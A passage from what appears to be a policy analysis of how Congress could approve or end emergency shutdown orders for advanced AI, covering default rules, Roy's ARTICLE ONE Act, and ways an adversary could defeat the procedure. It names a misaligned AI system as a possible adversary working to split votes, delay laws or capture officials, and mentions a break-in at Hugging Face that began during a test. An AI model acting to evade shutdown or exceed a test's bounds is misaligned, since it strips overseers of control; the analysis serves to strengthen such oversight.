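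The most important choice in this design is what happens by default on day 10. If the order lapses unless Congress approves it, a majority in either house can end it. If it continues unless Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval, opponents need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The second rule protects the order much better, but it would let a president shut down a company's main product with the support of only a third of one house. Requiring approval seems better for such a severe power, since the secretary has already had ten days to act alone.

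Congress probably could not choose a middle course in which the order ends if either house votes no but stays in force if Congress fails to vote. That would let one house cancel a legally binding order by itself, which the Supreme Court ruled out in *Chadha*. If the law requires approval, it has to treat a missed vote the same as a lost vote.

The prepared orders would also become outdated. A halt that Congress designed for the systems of 2027 might not cover those of 2029, so the commission would need to revise its drafts regularly, and Congress would have to pass the revisions.

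### The Article One Act

Representative Chip Roy's *ARTICLE ONE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would take a similar approach to national emergencies in general. Most new emergencies would end after 30 days unless Congress enacted a resolution approving them. Congress now has to enact a resolution to stop one.

The resolution would leave committee automatically after ten days. The Senate could then debate for up to four hours on whether to take it up and up to ten hours on the resolution itself. The House would have two hours. If Congress were in session, both houses could finish in about two weeks even if a committee refused to act. An approved emergency would last a year, compared with 60 days in the AI design.

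The bill would require the president to list the legal powers needed for the emergency. Members could amend the resolution only by removing powers or restoring ones the president had listed, so they could not add an unrelated subject such as preemption. In an AI emergency, Congress could keep a shutdown order and reject an excessive search power. But opponents of a training halt could also remove the power to inspect data centres, leaving a halt that officials could not verify. Orders written in advance avoid this risk, but members then have to accept or reject all the powers together.

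Under Roy's bill, a president who failed to win approval could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances during that term. The AI procedure would need a similar rule; otherwise the secretary could issue a new order every ten days. New evidence should count as a change in circumstances, because a model that looked harmless at first might later prove dangerous.

Roy's bill has a large gap for AI because it exempts emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law Trump used for his tariffs. A president who used that act alone could avoid the 30-day limit. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the act among the most promising existing powers for controlling advanced AI, along with export rules and the Defense Production Act. Roy's bill also would not limit shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, because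 they do not depend on a national emergency.

### Splitting the final majority

An adversary of the AI design might be a company, a foreign government or a misaligned AI system. Its most obvious target is the vote in the first ten days. The ban on amendments would stop it from adding a wedge issue to the text, and the ban on filibusters would keep 41 senators from blocking the vote.

The adversary could still persuade members to vote no. If the House supported an order by 230 to 205, 13 members changing sides would defeat it by 217 to 218. State law would be a good issue for the adversary to campaign on. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators not to give up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards. If an emergency order overrode state laws, an adversary could turn these groups' allies against the order, even though they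 want strong federal action on AI.

Drafters could reduce this risk by leaving preemption out of emergency orders. But some members might support the authorising law only if it included preemption, so the argument would move to the debate over that law.

### Blocking the authorising law

The authorising law is probably the easier target, because it would be an ordinary bill that opponents could amend or filibuster. Without having to persuade anyone that AI was safe, the adversary could encourage supporters to keep arguing about preemption, as they did throughout 2025 and 2026 without any known help from an AI system.

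Congress is most likely to pass such a law soon after a frightening incident. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but Congress had not passed it by early December. An adversary that could delay the law until attention faded would avoid the protected vote. A president could still try to use existing powers, but that would risk the kind of legal confusion that followed the June export controls.

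### Capturing the drafter or the secretary

Preparing orders in advance would give the public time to find mistakes, but it would also give lobbyists more time to influence the few people drafting them. A small change to a definition could be all the lobbyists need. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the bill's emergency power applies only to risks at that level. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not qualify unless officials could show that it might lead to harm on that scale.

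The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents that occur within "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exception is sensible because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it. But the Hugging Face break-in began during a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exception applied, even though Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test.

An adversary could also weaken the default. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed framework in which a federal body would evaluate models before release, but companies could release them anyway if the body missed its deadline. An opponent could undermine such a framework without changing its rules, by cutting the evaluators' staff so that they miss deadlines.

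Once the law was in place, the adversary could concentrate on the secretary who issues the orders. A two-week delay by the secretary could do more harm than opposition from a dozen senators. Congress could reduce this risk by letting either of two officials issue an order. If each had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly failing to act, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that both would fail would be 4 per cent. But if each also had a 5 per cent chance of issuing a needless order, the chance of at least one needless order would rise to almost 10 per cent. The protection would be weaker if both officials served the same president, who could tell them both to wait.

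### Switching the procedure off

An adversary with enough influence over the House could get it to cancel the vote. House leaders did this for tariffs in 2025 by hiding a clause in a routine rule. That kept the president's policy in force, but under the AI design, cancelling the vote would end the order on day 10, and members could say they had never voted against it. If the order instead stood until Congress enacted a disapproval, cancelling the vote would only help keep it in place.

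A recess could have the same effect, since one like the House's in autumn 2026 can last more than a month. Under Roy's bill, the Speaker and the Senate majority leader would recall members if they thought the public interest required it, but only if both minority leaders agreed, so any one of the four could stop a recall. An emergency that began in the first days of a recess that long would end before members returned, unless the Speaker brought the House back by other means. A law for AI emergencies could avoid this by recalling Congress automatically when the secretary issued an order.
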